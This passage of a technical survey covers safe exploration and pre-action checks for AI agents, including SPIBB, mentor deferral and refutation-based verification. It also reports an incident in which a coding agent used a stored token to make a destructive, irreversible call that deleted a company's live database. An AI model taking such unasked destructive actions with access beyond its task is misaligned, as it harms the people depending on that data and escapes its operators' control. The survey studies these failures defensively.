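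The models did better when the researchers divided the same number of queries among several independent runs and kept the best result. The paper proves that dividing the queries can't help an ideal searcher on these tasks, so the gain suggests that the models used a single long run badly. However, tasks full of traps reward exploration more than most real problems do, and the models tested are no longer the strongest.

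The names of actions can also discourage a language model from exploring. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, offered three models a choice of three actions with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and changed only the labels. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means always taking the best action and 1 means always taking the worst. When the model was told openly that it was solving a bandit problem and rewards didn't vary, Qwen3-32B had the following results:

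| Labels | Regret |
|---|---|
| Random letters and digits | 0.16 |
| "Highest" on the best action, "Lowest" on the worst | 0.00 |
| "Lowest" on the best action, "Highest" on the worst | 0.79 |
| UCB1, which doesn't see labels | 0.15 |

This model did about as well as UCB1 when the labels were meaningless, but it mostly kept taking the worst action when they were misleading. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was more robust to misleading labels, with a regret of 0.27, but its regret reached 0.56 when it had to recommend clothes and the labels clashed with common knowledge. Each condition had only ten runs. Still, a maintenance agent could plausibly make the same mistake if one of its commands is called "safe restart" and another "forced restart".

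### When agents repeat tests too often

When measurements are noisy, an agent also has to decide whether to try something new or repeat a test that went well. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory that searches for the best of 160,000 protein variants. The agent takes 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, and then must choose one variant. Each reading has an error of about 7 percent, and most variants don't work at all. The simulation used one artificial set of variants and two sets of real protein data, one of them for the protein GB1, with the names scrambled so that models couldn't rely on memory.

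They compared five models with a simple rule that tries small changes to its best variant and repeats a fixed number of tests. The best variant in each set is worth 8.76.

| Agent | Repeated tests, artificial set | Value of final choice | Repeated tests, GB1 | Value of final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
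| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On GB1, the best variants differ enough that measuring each one once usually ranks them correctly, so repeating tests is mostly a waste. DeepSeek V3.1 measured only 2.4 different variants per campaign on average. On the artificial set, the best variants are nearly equal, so some repetition helps. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few tests there, and in 78 percent of campaigns it chose a variant it had measured only once.

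The comparison somewhat favors the simple rule, because Karim and Keon chose its number of repetitions after seeing which worked best. GPT-6.1 Sol may also have beaten the rule on GB1. The agents had no tools, and their only memory was the record in their prompt, so an agent with better software around it might do better.

Telling a model to explore, or letting it reason for longer, may not be enough. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), exploration appeared in 92 percent of the reasoning models' written reasoning. But the strength of the stated intention to explore did not correlate with how new the models' choices were on two measures, and correlated only weakly on a third. Karim and Keon found that a summary of past readings hardly changed how often the models repeated tests. A list of ten untried variants helped much more. On GB1, the list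 raised the value of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and DeepSeek V3.1's final choices by more than three points.

Those two models could no longer come up with variants to try, which is understandable when the variants are strings of scrambled letters. Language models can be good at suggesting actions that have meaningful descriptions. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that models helped by proposing candidates from large sets of this kind, but were worse than a simple linear regression at using existing data to choose the best action.

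The designer of a maintenance agent could therefore let the language model propose repairs and have a short program choose among them with UCB1 or Thompson sampling. The program would count each repair's successes and failures and ignore its name, so calling a repair a "safe restart" would give it no advantage. The program would also need a list of actions it must never try, because it can't learn from counts that an action is irreversible until the agent has taken it.

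## Keeping to a known policy or asking for help when data are short

When an action is promising but too risky to try, the agent can follow an existing policy or hand the decision to someone who knows more. Both options are the opposite of R-MAX's optimism about unfamiliar actions. They require a policy or a person whose results are already acceptable.

### Copying the baseline where the count is low

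Suppose a company has records of how its operators handled slow services, and a designer wants to train an agent on them without letting it experiment. The operators' way of acting is the baseline policy. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose a method, SPIBB, that departs from the baseline only where there are enough records:

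1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the records, and estimate its rewards and next states.
2. Mark every pair that occurs fewer than N times, where N is a threshold that the designer chooses.
3. For each marked pair, copy the probability with which the baseline takes that action in that state.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
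5. Recalculate the values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

The paper illustrates step 4 with four actions in one state. The table below takes its values and probabilities from the paper, but the action names and the counts for 80 incidents are invented. N is 20, so waiting and rolling back are marked.

| Action | Count | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
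|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Plain restart | 32 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Cache-filling restart | 24 | 3 | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Roll back | 16 | 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An agent that trusted every estimate would always roll back, for an estimated value of 4. SPIBB's policy has an estimated value of only 3.0, compared with 2.6 for the baseline. But if the 16 rollbacks were lucky and rolling back is really worth 0, then always rolling back is worth 0, the baseline is worth 1.8, and SPIBB's policy is worth 2.2. SPIBB's improvement over the baseline is still 0.4, because both policies roll back equally often and an error in the estimate for rolling back affects them equally.

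The looser variant may take a marked action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. Here it stops waiting, which raises the expected value to 3.2. But if waiting is really worth 10, the baseline is worth 3.5 and the variant has made things worse, so it has no guarantee. It still did better than the strict version in most of the experiments, probably because the actions a sensible baseline rarely takes are usually poor ones.

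Like R-MAX, both versions ignore an estimate until the count reaches the threshold and then trust it fully. Soft baseline bootstrapping, another method from 2019, instead randomizes between the baseline and the policy that looks best in the data. However, *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the method's guarantee relies on an assumption that rarely holds, and credits this objection to a 2022 study by Scholl and colleagues.

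Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares, where a move goes in the intended direction 75 percent of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 random data sets and trained a policy on each. Ordinary learning, which trusts every estimate, beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1 percent of runs were very poor, sometimes even with large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large data set might contain only one or two examples of them, and a lucky result could make such an action look excellent. The looser variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1 percent of runs, and the strict version was slightly behind. With N at 20, both were safe and scored close to the best possible on large data sets.

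SPIBB can also work with a neural network if the designer replaces the count with a sum of similarities. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues gave each past case of the same action a score of 1 minus its distance from the present state, or zero if the distance was above 1. Three cases at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4 therefore count as 1.3 observations. A standard deep learning method did worse than the baseline on average. The SPIBB version improved the average with N as low as 1, and improved the worst 10 percent of runs once N was at least 8.

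The theory assumes that the baseline produced the records and acted only on information the agent can also see. The operators who checked the disk before restarting a service violate this assumption. Their log shows so few failed restarts that SPIBB might start restarting services with damaged disks too.

### Thresholds in proofs and in practice

SPIBB comes with a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than a chosen loss, ζ. The threshold this requires is

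N = 32V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA2ˢ/δ),

where V is the largest possible total discounted reward, γ is the discount factor, S is the number of states and A the number of actions. (The exponent of 2 is also the number of states.) With 100 states, four actions, V at 1, γ at 0.95, ζ at 0.1 and δ at 10 percent, the formula gives about 100 million observations for each pair that the agent wants to treat differently from the baseline.

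Most of this comes from the term 2ˢ, which allows for an action leading to any of the 100 states. Wienhöft and colleagues reduce it by breaking each outcome into a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a restart leaves the service healthy 90 percent of the time, slow 6 percent and down 4 percent. The first question is whether the service is healthy, and the answer is yes with probability 0.9. If it isn't, the second question is whether it is slow, and the answer is yes with probability 0.6. Multiplying the 0.1 chance that the service isn't healthy by 0.6 gives the original 6 percent. Each question has only two answers, so it needs a much smaller allowance for error.

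These extra questions exist only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change. The logarithm becomes ln(8S²A²/δ), and the threshold falls to about 21 million. (The paper gives the reduction as a factor of 10 at around 100 states, but its formulas give 4.8.) A tighter calculation for when there are only two possible results lowers the threshold further, to about 16 million. A service that needed restarting once a minute would take 30 years to provide that many observations. Wienhöft and colleagues note that more than 10 million observations per pair is infeasible in practice.

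Users therefore choose the threshold N by trial. Laroche and colleagues used values such as 5, 10 and 20. On their grid, with V at 1 and δ at 10 percent, the proof for a threshold of 20 only limits the loss to about 126, although the total reward can't exceed 1. The proof is too weak to be useful at the thresholds people use, so the support for those thresholds comes from experiments.

Wienhöft and colleagues ran such experiments on three test problems, two with 25 states and one with 376. They picked a threshold for standard SPIBB, calculated the loss it permitted, and used their own formulas to find smaller thresholds with the same permitted loss. On the grid, for example, the yes-or-no bound lowered the threshold from 20 to 11. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times for every size of data set. The lower thresholds let the agent improve sooner. On the grid, the agent using the tightest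 bound started to beat the baseline with about half as much data. With ordinary learning, the worst 1 and 10 percent of runs fell well below the baseline in all three problems for several sizes of data set.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

SPIBB needs a fixed set of records and a count, or a substitute for one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that learns as it acts and may never see the same state twice. The agent starts with a list of world models, each a complete hypothesis about how its surroundings respond to its actions, and updates the probability of each model as it observes results.

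A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. It collects its most probable models until together they cover more than β of the probability. For each policy, it then finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts, and it chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. A simplified example with two actions and values between 0 and 1 shows the effect:

| World model | Probability | Restart at once | Move traffic away, then restart |
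|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | 80% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Long job in progress | 17% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Damaged disk | 3% | 0 | 0.5 |

On average, restarting at once is worth 0.77 and moving traffic first is worth 0.68, so an ordinary agent restarts at once. A pessimistic agent with β at 75 percent does the same, because it considers only the memory leak. With β at 95 percent, it also considers the long job. The lowest value is then 0.3 for restarting at once and 0.6 for moving traffic first, so it moves the traffic first.

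The agent can also defer to a mentor, which may be a person or an existing policy known to be safe. To decide, it randomly draws a world model according to its beliefs and a model of how the mentor behaves. It calculates what that mentor would achieve in that world, and defers if the result exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. It always defers if its pessimistic value is zero. Suppose instead that its pessimistic value is 0.6, the drawn mentor would achieve 0.9, and the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with 15 percent probability.

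Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designer doesn't need to describe the event or even think of it in advance.

The proof pairs the true world model with a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, every observation is equally likely under both models. If β is high enough, the second model therefore stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that would cause the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent chooses a different plan or, if every plan has a pessimistic value of zero, defers to the mentor.

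The chance that the agent breaks this rule is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's initial probability. If that probability is one in 1,000, guaranteeing a chance of at most 5 percent requires a β of at least 99.995 percent. The list of models has to include both the true model and the twin, so the guarantee covers only events that a program can detect within the models' computing limits.

A list of models broad enough to include the true model of a real service is far too large for the agent to update. Cohen and Hutter state that their agent is tractable only when the set of models is very simple, and they offer the agent as a guide for approximations. The results about performance and deferring hold only in the limit, so we can't tell from them how many questions the mentor will have to answer.

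### Asking someone who knows the right action

No trial-and-error rule can make every unknown action safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which before it acts. The agent can guarantee a good result only if it has another source of information.

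*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help. It scores each action by its chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any harm the agent can't repair. The agent tries to maximize the product of these chances over all its decisions. A low average risk is not enough, because if each action is 99.9 percent safe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 actions is only 37 percent. The agent never observes these chances and learns only by asking the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

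To avoid asking every time, the agent must apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume it can do this when the situations are similar. If the agent uses the mentor's action from one situation in another, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks about an ever smaller share of its decisions can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose it makes a million decisions, each based on one measurement between 0 and 1, and that this range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, but knowing which one doesn't help the agent choose in the others. Each wrong action adds an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. If the agent asks about 1,000 sections and guesses in the rest, it will be wrong about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding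 a catastrophe is roughly one in 77,000. Asking once in every section would solve this problem, but there is always a harder one with more sections than the agent has questions.

The agent can do better if the mentor follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn. Technically, the mentor's policy must come from a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension, or from one with a finite VC dimension if the situations also vary smoothly enough. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary combinations of answers a class can fit. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights, but it asks in two cases:

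- It asks at random with a small probability, so that it keeps learning which policies match the mentor.
- It asks if the mentor has never chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation.

The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each one. As the run gets longer, the agent's total chance of causing a catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks for help approaches zero.

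How soon this happens depends heavily on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits for a million decisions are as follows:

| Measurements | Number of questions | Extra risk compared with the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

With ten measurements, the run would have to be about four trillion times longer to halve the share of questions. These are worst-case limits, and a real mentor may be much more predictable. But a proof that the rate of questions goes to zero doesn't give a designer reason to assume the questions will stop soon.

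An agent can avoid catastrophe and still accomplish nothing. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) had already proved a limit on lost reward in environments with traps, which are states the agent can't recover from. Her agent draws a hypothesis about the world according to its beliefs and plans for it, while a separate routine picks the occasional action to delegate to an advisor. The result covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must configure the algorithm for a particular discount rate in advance.

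The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the earlier work from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. So, unlike the R-MAX guarantee, this one still compares an agent that deletes a database with a mentor who kept it. Under assumptions like those of the 2024 paper, the average loss per decision and the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help both go to zero. The algorithm doesn't need to change, because any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The limit on lost reward again gets much weaker as the number of measurements grows.

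If all 20 of the maintenance agent's restarts were on quiet nights, an agent of this kind would probably ask before restarting at noon, because noon traffic is far from anything in its record. A damaged disk would not lead it to ask if its measurements don't include the disk.

### Does caution freeze the agent?

A cautious agent can get stuck, like the one that wrongly rates daytime restarts as dangerous and never tries them. In the grid experiment, Laroche and colleagues also tested a method that plans for the worst case without falling back on a baseline. The agent trained this way stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and ignored the goal. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

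SPIBB avoids this trap because a marked action keeps its usual probability. The policy in the table still rolls back in 20 percent of incidents, so after another 80 incidents the records should contain about 32 rollbacks, enough to pass the threshold of 20. The agent can then be retrained and, if rollbacks still look best, use them more often. The looser variant no longer chooses to wait, so it learns nothing more about waiting. Laroche and colleagues therefore suggest that the strict version may be better when training happens in several rounds.

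The choice of N determines how free the agent is to depart from the baseline. If N is 21 million, the agent would copy the baseline for as long as the service exists. If N is 20, it can improve on the baseline after a few dozen incidents, but without a meaningful guarantee. The designer of a payment system might therefore keep the baseline and work on better checks instead.

An agent with a mentor can learn from the mentor's answers without taking the risk itself. It can also outperform the mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that people often overlook patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real, and that a 99 percent pessimistic agent could exploit them.

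But the improvement comes from choosing better among things the mentor already does. The theorem about unprecedented events applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to use a good new repair. SPIBB has a similar limit. If the operators always restarted a slow service, the records contain no other action, and SPIBB will always restart it too.

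### When the baseline or the mentor is bad

A guarantee of doing about as well as the baseline is of little use if the baseline is poor. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on random problems with 50 states and baselines of varying quality. When the baseline chose actions almost at random, ordinary learning did better than SPIBB on small data sets, both on average and in its worst runs. That baseline was easy to beat, and its data covered many different actions. SPIBB caught up with more data. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1 percent of runs.

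A designer who has a poor baseline should therefore lower N or find a better baseline before training. If the poor baseline also always does the same thing, lowering N won't help, because the records contain no other actions to switch to.

A dangerous mentor is a worse problem than an unskilled one. If the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, the 2024 algorithm can match it and still cause one. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build a high-stakes application if no almost always safe mentor exists for it. The pessimistic agent has a related weakness. Once its mentor has deleted a database, deletion is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem no longer rules out the agent deleting one too.

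Kosoy's result requires less skill from the mentor. According to the 2025 paper, her agent can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. For the maintenance agent, a careful operator who sometimes picks a slow repair would be a better mentor than an expert who occasionally takes a shortcut with live data.

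An agent using these methods decides whether to ask for help based on how unfamiliar the situation is or how much better the mentor might do, without weighing the demand on the mentor's time. The methods also assume that the mentor can see what matters. An operator asked to approve a noon restart may know no more than the agent about the state of the disk if both rely on the same dashboard.

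## Kinds of check an agent can run before it acts, and what they catch

Even when the dashboard shows nothing wrong, a command that reads the disk's error log might reveal damage. A check can expose an error only if it brings in something that the agent's estimate left out. Checks therefore differ mainly in where their information comes from. For a noon restart, the maintenance agent could choose among these:

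| Check | Example before a restart | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules about the action's form | Parse the command and look up the tool | Typing errors, unknown options, forbidden kinds of action | Whether the action will do any good |
| Read-only query | Read the traffic, the disk log and the list of running jobs | A condition missing from the estimate | Conditions nobody queries, and changes after the query |
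| Dry run or simulation | Restart a copy of the service | Effects that the copy reproduces | Differences between the copy and the live service |
| Second predictor | Have another model estimate the risk | Mistakes that only the first model makes | Mistakes that both models make |
| Person | Ask the operator on duty | Plans, intentions and facts that no system records | Facts that the operator can't see either |

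### Checking the form of an action

A check of form tests whether a command would carry out the action that the outcome estimate is about, not whether the estimate is right. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how well a program can do this without running the command, using 9,930 commands for 482 tools on a Linux computer. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples from a public collection. The other 7,944 were invalid, divided equally among four faults: a tool that doesn't exist, broken syntax, a long option that the tool doesn't have, and a short option that the tool doesn't have.

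The checker parses the command, checks whether the tool exists, and compares each option with those in the tool's help text. It caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of the valid ones. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, which had failed to extract some real options from the help texts. The syntax and existence checks caught every error of the two kinds they cover. Those two kinds made up half of all the errors only because Althoubi put equal numbers of each kind in the test.

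When the checker ignored one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0 percent and it caught just as many errors. But the test contained no errors involving that type of option, so ignoring it couldn't have caused any misses. Althoubi recommends blocking a command for broken syntax or a missing tool, but only warning about a suspicious option.

The warnings would be less reliable in practice than these rates suggest, because 80 percent of the test commands were invalid. If only 20 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the checker would, at the original rates, flag about 19 of them but also 98 of the 980 valid ones, so only about one warning in six would be correct. Althoubi also tried 42 commands written by a Claude model, but all of them were valid, so that test can't show how many real errors the checker would catch.

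An invalid command often produces an error message, so the agent can try again. A silent failure is worse because the action takes effect in the wrong place without an error. For example, if someone adds a line above lines 40 to 52 after an agent reads the file, an edit to those line numbers overwrites the wrong lines. Althoubi studied this problem with 640 edits to 224 files of Python code. After a shift of one line, edits by line number silently damaged 99.1 percent of files. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7 percent of the time even without a shift, because some files contained several functions with the same name.

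Edits that quote the code they replace are safer, because the program can search for the quoted code and reject the edit if it isn't there. Accepting approximate matches makes more edits succeed but brings back some silent failures, at rates of 2.3 percent for single edits and 39 percent for edits that change several places at once.

Althoubi's edit checker, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if the quotation is long enough, the similarity is at least 90 percent, and the best match beats the second best by at least 20 percentage points. Otherwise, it refuses the edit. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but the trials reused the same edits in many formats, so there were fewer than 8,320 independent observations. Robust-Apply also refused often, and it correctly applied 51 percent of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98 percent for the more permissive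 method.

Even a perfect check of a command's form will pass a command that restarts the wrong service, restarts the right one at the wrong time, or deletes the wrong files. Althoubi's checkers have no information about the agent's goal, so they can't distinguish a harmful command from a useful one if both are valid.

### A valid command that deleted a live database

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. The agent ran into a problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway.

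Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a single call to Railway erased PocketOS's database and its backups. Some of the company's customers could find no records for people who had come to pick up their cars. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent found an access token, a password for programs, stored on disk. It used the token to call an older part of Railway's programming interface, which at that time deleted data immediately and offered no way to undo the deletion. Railway later recovered the data.

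*It took 9 seconds* (Business Today, 2026) quotes the agent's reply when the founder asked for an explanation. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether several environments shared the volume. A language model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but the deletion did reach the live system, so if the agent assumed it would stay within staging, it was mistaken.

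The command and the token were both valid, so a check of form like Althoubi's would have let the command through. A read-only query listing the environments that used the volume would have exposed the mistake. Reading the documentation would have exposed a different mistake, because the agent could have learned that the deletion was irreversible, though not what the volume contained. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another volume, an employee quotes the interface's documentation: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the company's website.

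The agent had a written rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but the rule was about git, a tool for managing versions of code, and the deletion went through Railway. More importantly, only the agent enforced the rule. A separate program that held back every deletion, whatever the agent believed about it, would have prevented the loss without any information about the volume.

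### Looking for evidence against an action

A read-only query shows whether the current situation resembles the past cases that the agent's estimate is based on. For example, if the query shows that traffic is heavier than it was during any past restart, the agent learns that its record may not apply, but it doesn't learn how often restarts fail in such traffic. The result can also go out of date, because a long job may start between the query and the restart.

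Choosing what to query is the harder problem. The PocketOS agent could have confirmed that the volume existed and that its token worked, and both answers would have supported the deletion. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that a wrong action can pass every check for supporting evidence. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the guests. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest canceled.

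Their method, BLACKSWAN, lets an agent read freely but intercepts any action that would change something. It then has the same model work through four steps:

1. **Expect.** The model states what this action should accomplish, for example that a restart will make the service fast again without losing any work.
2. **Suspect.** It lists specific ways in which that prediction could be false, such as a job in progress or a damaged disk. It ties each one to a part of the proposed code, such as the service's name.
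3. **Test.** It looks for evidence on every suspicion, either in what it has already seen or through new actions that change nothing.
4. **Decide.** If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent drops the action and drafts another, which goes through the same steps. Otherwise it acts.

The model has to finish the list of suspicions before it makes any new queries. Otherwise, it could list only those it predicts will be easy to dismiss.

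Oh and colleagues tested BLACKSWAN mainly on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which an agent carries out requests for a fictitious user. They compared it with ReAct, which acts at once, and ACE, which prepares by writing a playbook from training tasks. They also compared it with ACCORD, which checks before each change whether the conditions for it hold. All the agents used the model Qwen3.5-27B. The table shows the share of the 417 hardest tasks that each completed:

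| Method | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no check | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACE, playbook | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| ACCORD, looks for support | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| BLACKSWAN, looks for refutation | 84.7% | 81.5% |

The original ACCORD paper reports 69.8 percent with extended reasoning. Its code wasn't available, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt the method from the description, and their version may be weaker. BLACKSWAN still beats the published figure by 14.9 percentage points. On 168 easier tasks, it completed 88.3 percent with extended reasoning, compared with 81.5 percent for the best published or measured alternative.

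BLACKSWAN raised the success rate on the simulated store WebShop from 38.1 percent with no check to 50.8 percent. It also did better than ReAct with three other models in AppWorld, while ACCORD did worse than no check with one small model.

A further experiment tested the effect of the search's direction separately from that of the written list. When the model had to write its list before testing, it completed 81.6 percent of the hard tasks if it looked for refutation and 76.0 percent if it looked for support. When it formed its doubts while testing, the rates were 72.7 and 72.6 percent. So telling an agent to look for reasons it might be wrong made almost no difference unless it had to commit to specific reasons first.

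BLACKSWAN also made the agent look in more places. In 53 percent of ACCORD's failures, none of its checks had read anything from the app where the error occurred, compared with 11 percent of BLACKSWAN's. With the extra reading and reasoning, BLACKSWAN used between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much computation as ReAct, depending on the model and on how Oh and colleagues counted it.

Its most common remaining error was leaving out a required change, which is hard to catch because the agent never proposes the missing action. An ambiguous instruction can also raise the same suspicion repeatedly, with no query that settles it. Oh and colleagues suggest asking the user in such cases.

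BLACKSWAN also takes the action if that is the only way to test a suspicion about it. This is reasonable when the suspected problem is a temporary network fault, but dangerous when the action is a deletion. For a payment system, the designer should reverse this rule so that an unresolved suspicion of permanent damage blocks the action.

Learning which checks to make can help more than using a larger model. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied checks made after an agent had finished a computer task, to judge whether it had succeeded. Without special training, models ranging from one with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 judged correctly in 68 to 70 percent of cases. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 74 percent after training on which checks had led to correct judgments.

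In one example, the task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 started comparing the slides one by one and never reached a verdict. The trained model searched for a slide without notes, found one and stopped. An agent deciding whether it is safe to delete a volume can likewise search for one live service that uses it, instead of collecting signs that the volume belongs to staging.

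### Trying the action on a copy or in a model

Some tools have a dry-run mode, which lists what a command would change without changing it. Before a deletion, this list may show that the command would delete the wrong data. It is little help before a restart, because the agent needs to know whether the service will come back up, and the list doesn't show that.

Restarting a copy does test this, and can reveal a broken configuration or a missing file. But a copy without users won't reproduce the overload when a busy service loses its cache. Some designers instead run the real action and undo it if something goes wrong. Althoubi points out that this works only if something reports an error. An edit that silently damages a file won't trigger the undo.

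When no copy is available, an agent can use a learned world model instead. The survey by Li and colleagues describes three ways to use a language model's predictions to screen actions before they run. The simplest blocks an action unless the model predicts success. The second ranks several candidates. In software repair, for example, a model writes an imagined test report for each candidate, and only the repair with the best report goes on to real tests. The third rejects all the candidates if none looks good enough and gives the agent reasons, and the agent then drafts new ones. On a set of web tasks, this third method consistently did better than ranking alone.

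This kind of gate depends on accurate predictions. According to the survey, language models without special training are unreliable at predicting even simple text games, particularly changes that happen without any action by the agent. Training on recorded transitions helps a lot in structured environments but less in an online store. In simulations of company systems, current models often failed to predict side effects that spread through parts they couldn't observe. A maintenance agent needs a gate to catch these side effects, such as a restart that cuts off another service.

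If the gate wrongly blocks a restart, the mistake stays hidden, as it does with any overly cautious agent. To estimate how often the gate makes this mistake, the designer has to run some of the blocked restarts on a copy of the system.

The world model and the agent are often the same language model with different prompts, or they learned from the same records. If both learned from the operators' log, and that log contained no restarts of services with damaged disks, their agreement adds no evidence about what such a restart would do.

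### A second opinion from another model

The second predictor can judge whether a proposed action is right without simulating anything. Suppose the maintenance agent proposes 1,000 restarts, of which 50 would fail, and a second model catches 80 percent of failures whatever their cause. Ten failures get through. But if 40 of the 50 are due to damaged disks and neither model has any information about disks, the second model can catch at most 80 percent of the other ten, so at least 42 get through.

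Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, tested second opinions on simulated household robots. At each step, the agent proposed 16 actions, a checker rated each one five times, and the agent took the action with the highest average rating. Agent and checker started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table shows the share of tasks completed on two sets of tasks:

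| Arrangement | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 65% | 44% |
| With an untrained checker | 64% | 44% |
| With a checker trained on mistakes | 71% | 49% |

To train the checker, Singhi and colleagues had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, rewrite successful runs to include mistakes, such as fetching the wrong object or switching on a microwave before opening it. The agent had learned only from successes, so the checker had information that the agent lacked. The checker also improved larger agents. With its help, a model more than 20 times the checker's size went from 30 to 38 percent on EB-ALFRED.

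The untrained checker may have failed because it shared the agent's mistakes, or because a small model is a poor judge of actions. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

A checker can also inherit an error from the agent's description of the scene. A version of the checker that never saw the robot's camera image did just as well on LangR and nearly as well on EB-ALFRED, because it could read that description. If the agent describes a sponge as a ball, this version cannot detect the mistake. Singhi and colleagues suspect that their tasks contain few scenes where such details matter.

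BLACKSWAN also uses one model to propose and to check, yet it improved results considerably without extra training. It used a larger model on different tasks, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But BLACKSWAN's checks gather new observations, while the household checker uses only what the agent has already seen and written. For the maintenance agent, having the same model read the disk log would therefore probably help more than having a second model reread the agent's reasoning.

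### Asking a person

A human operator may know things the agent can't find with a query, such as that a sale starts at noon, that a colleague is already repairing the disk, or that the user who asked for a "cleanup" meant old log files, not old customer records. These facts can change both which outcome the agent should aim for and how likely that outcome is.

But people can't review every action of a fast agent, and they usually rely on what the agent tells them when they decide. The PocketOS agent didn't ask for confirmation. If it had asked to delete a staging volume, someone who also believed the volume belonged only to staging might have agreed.

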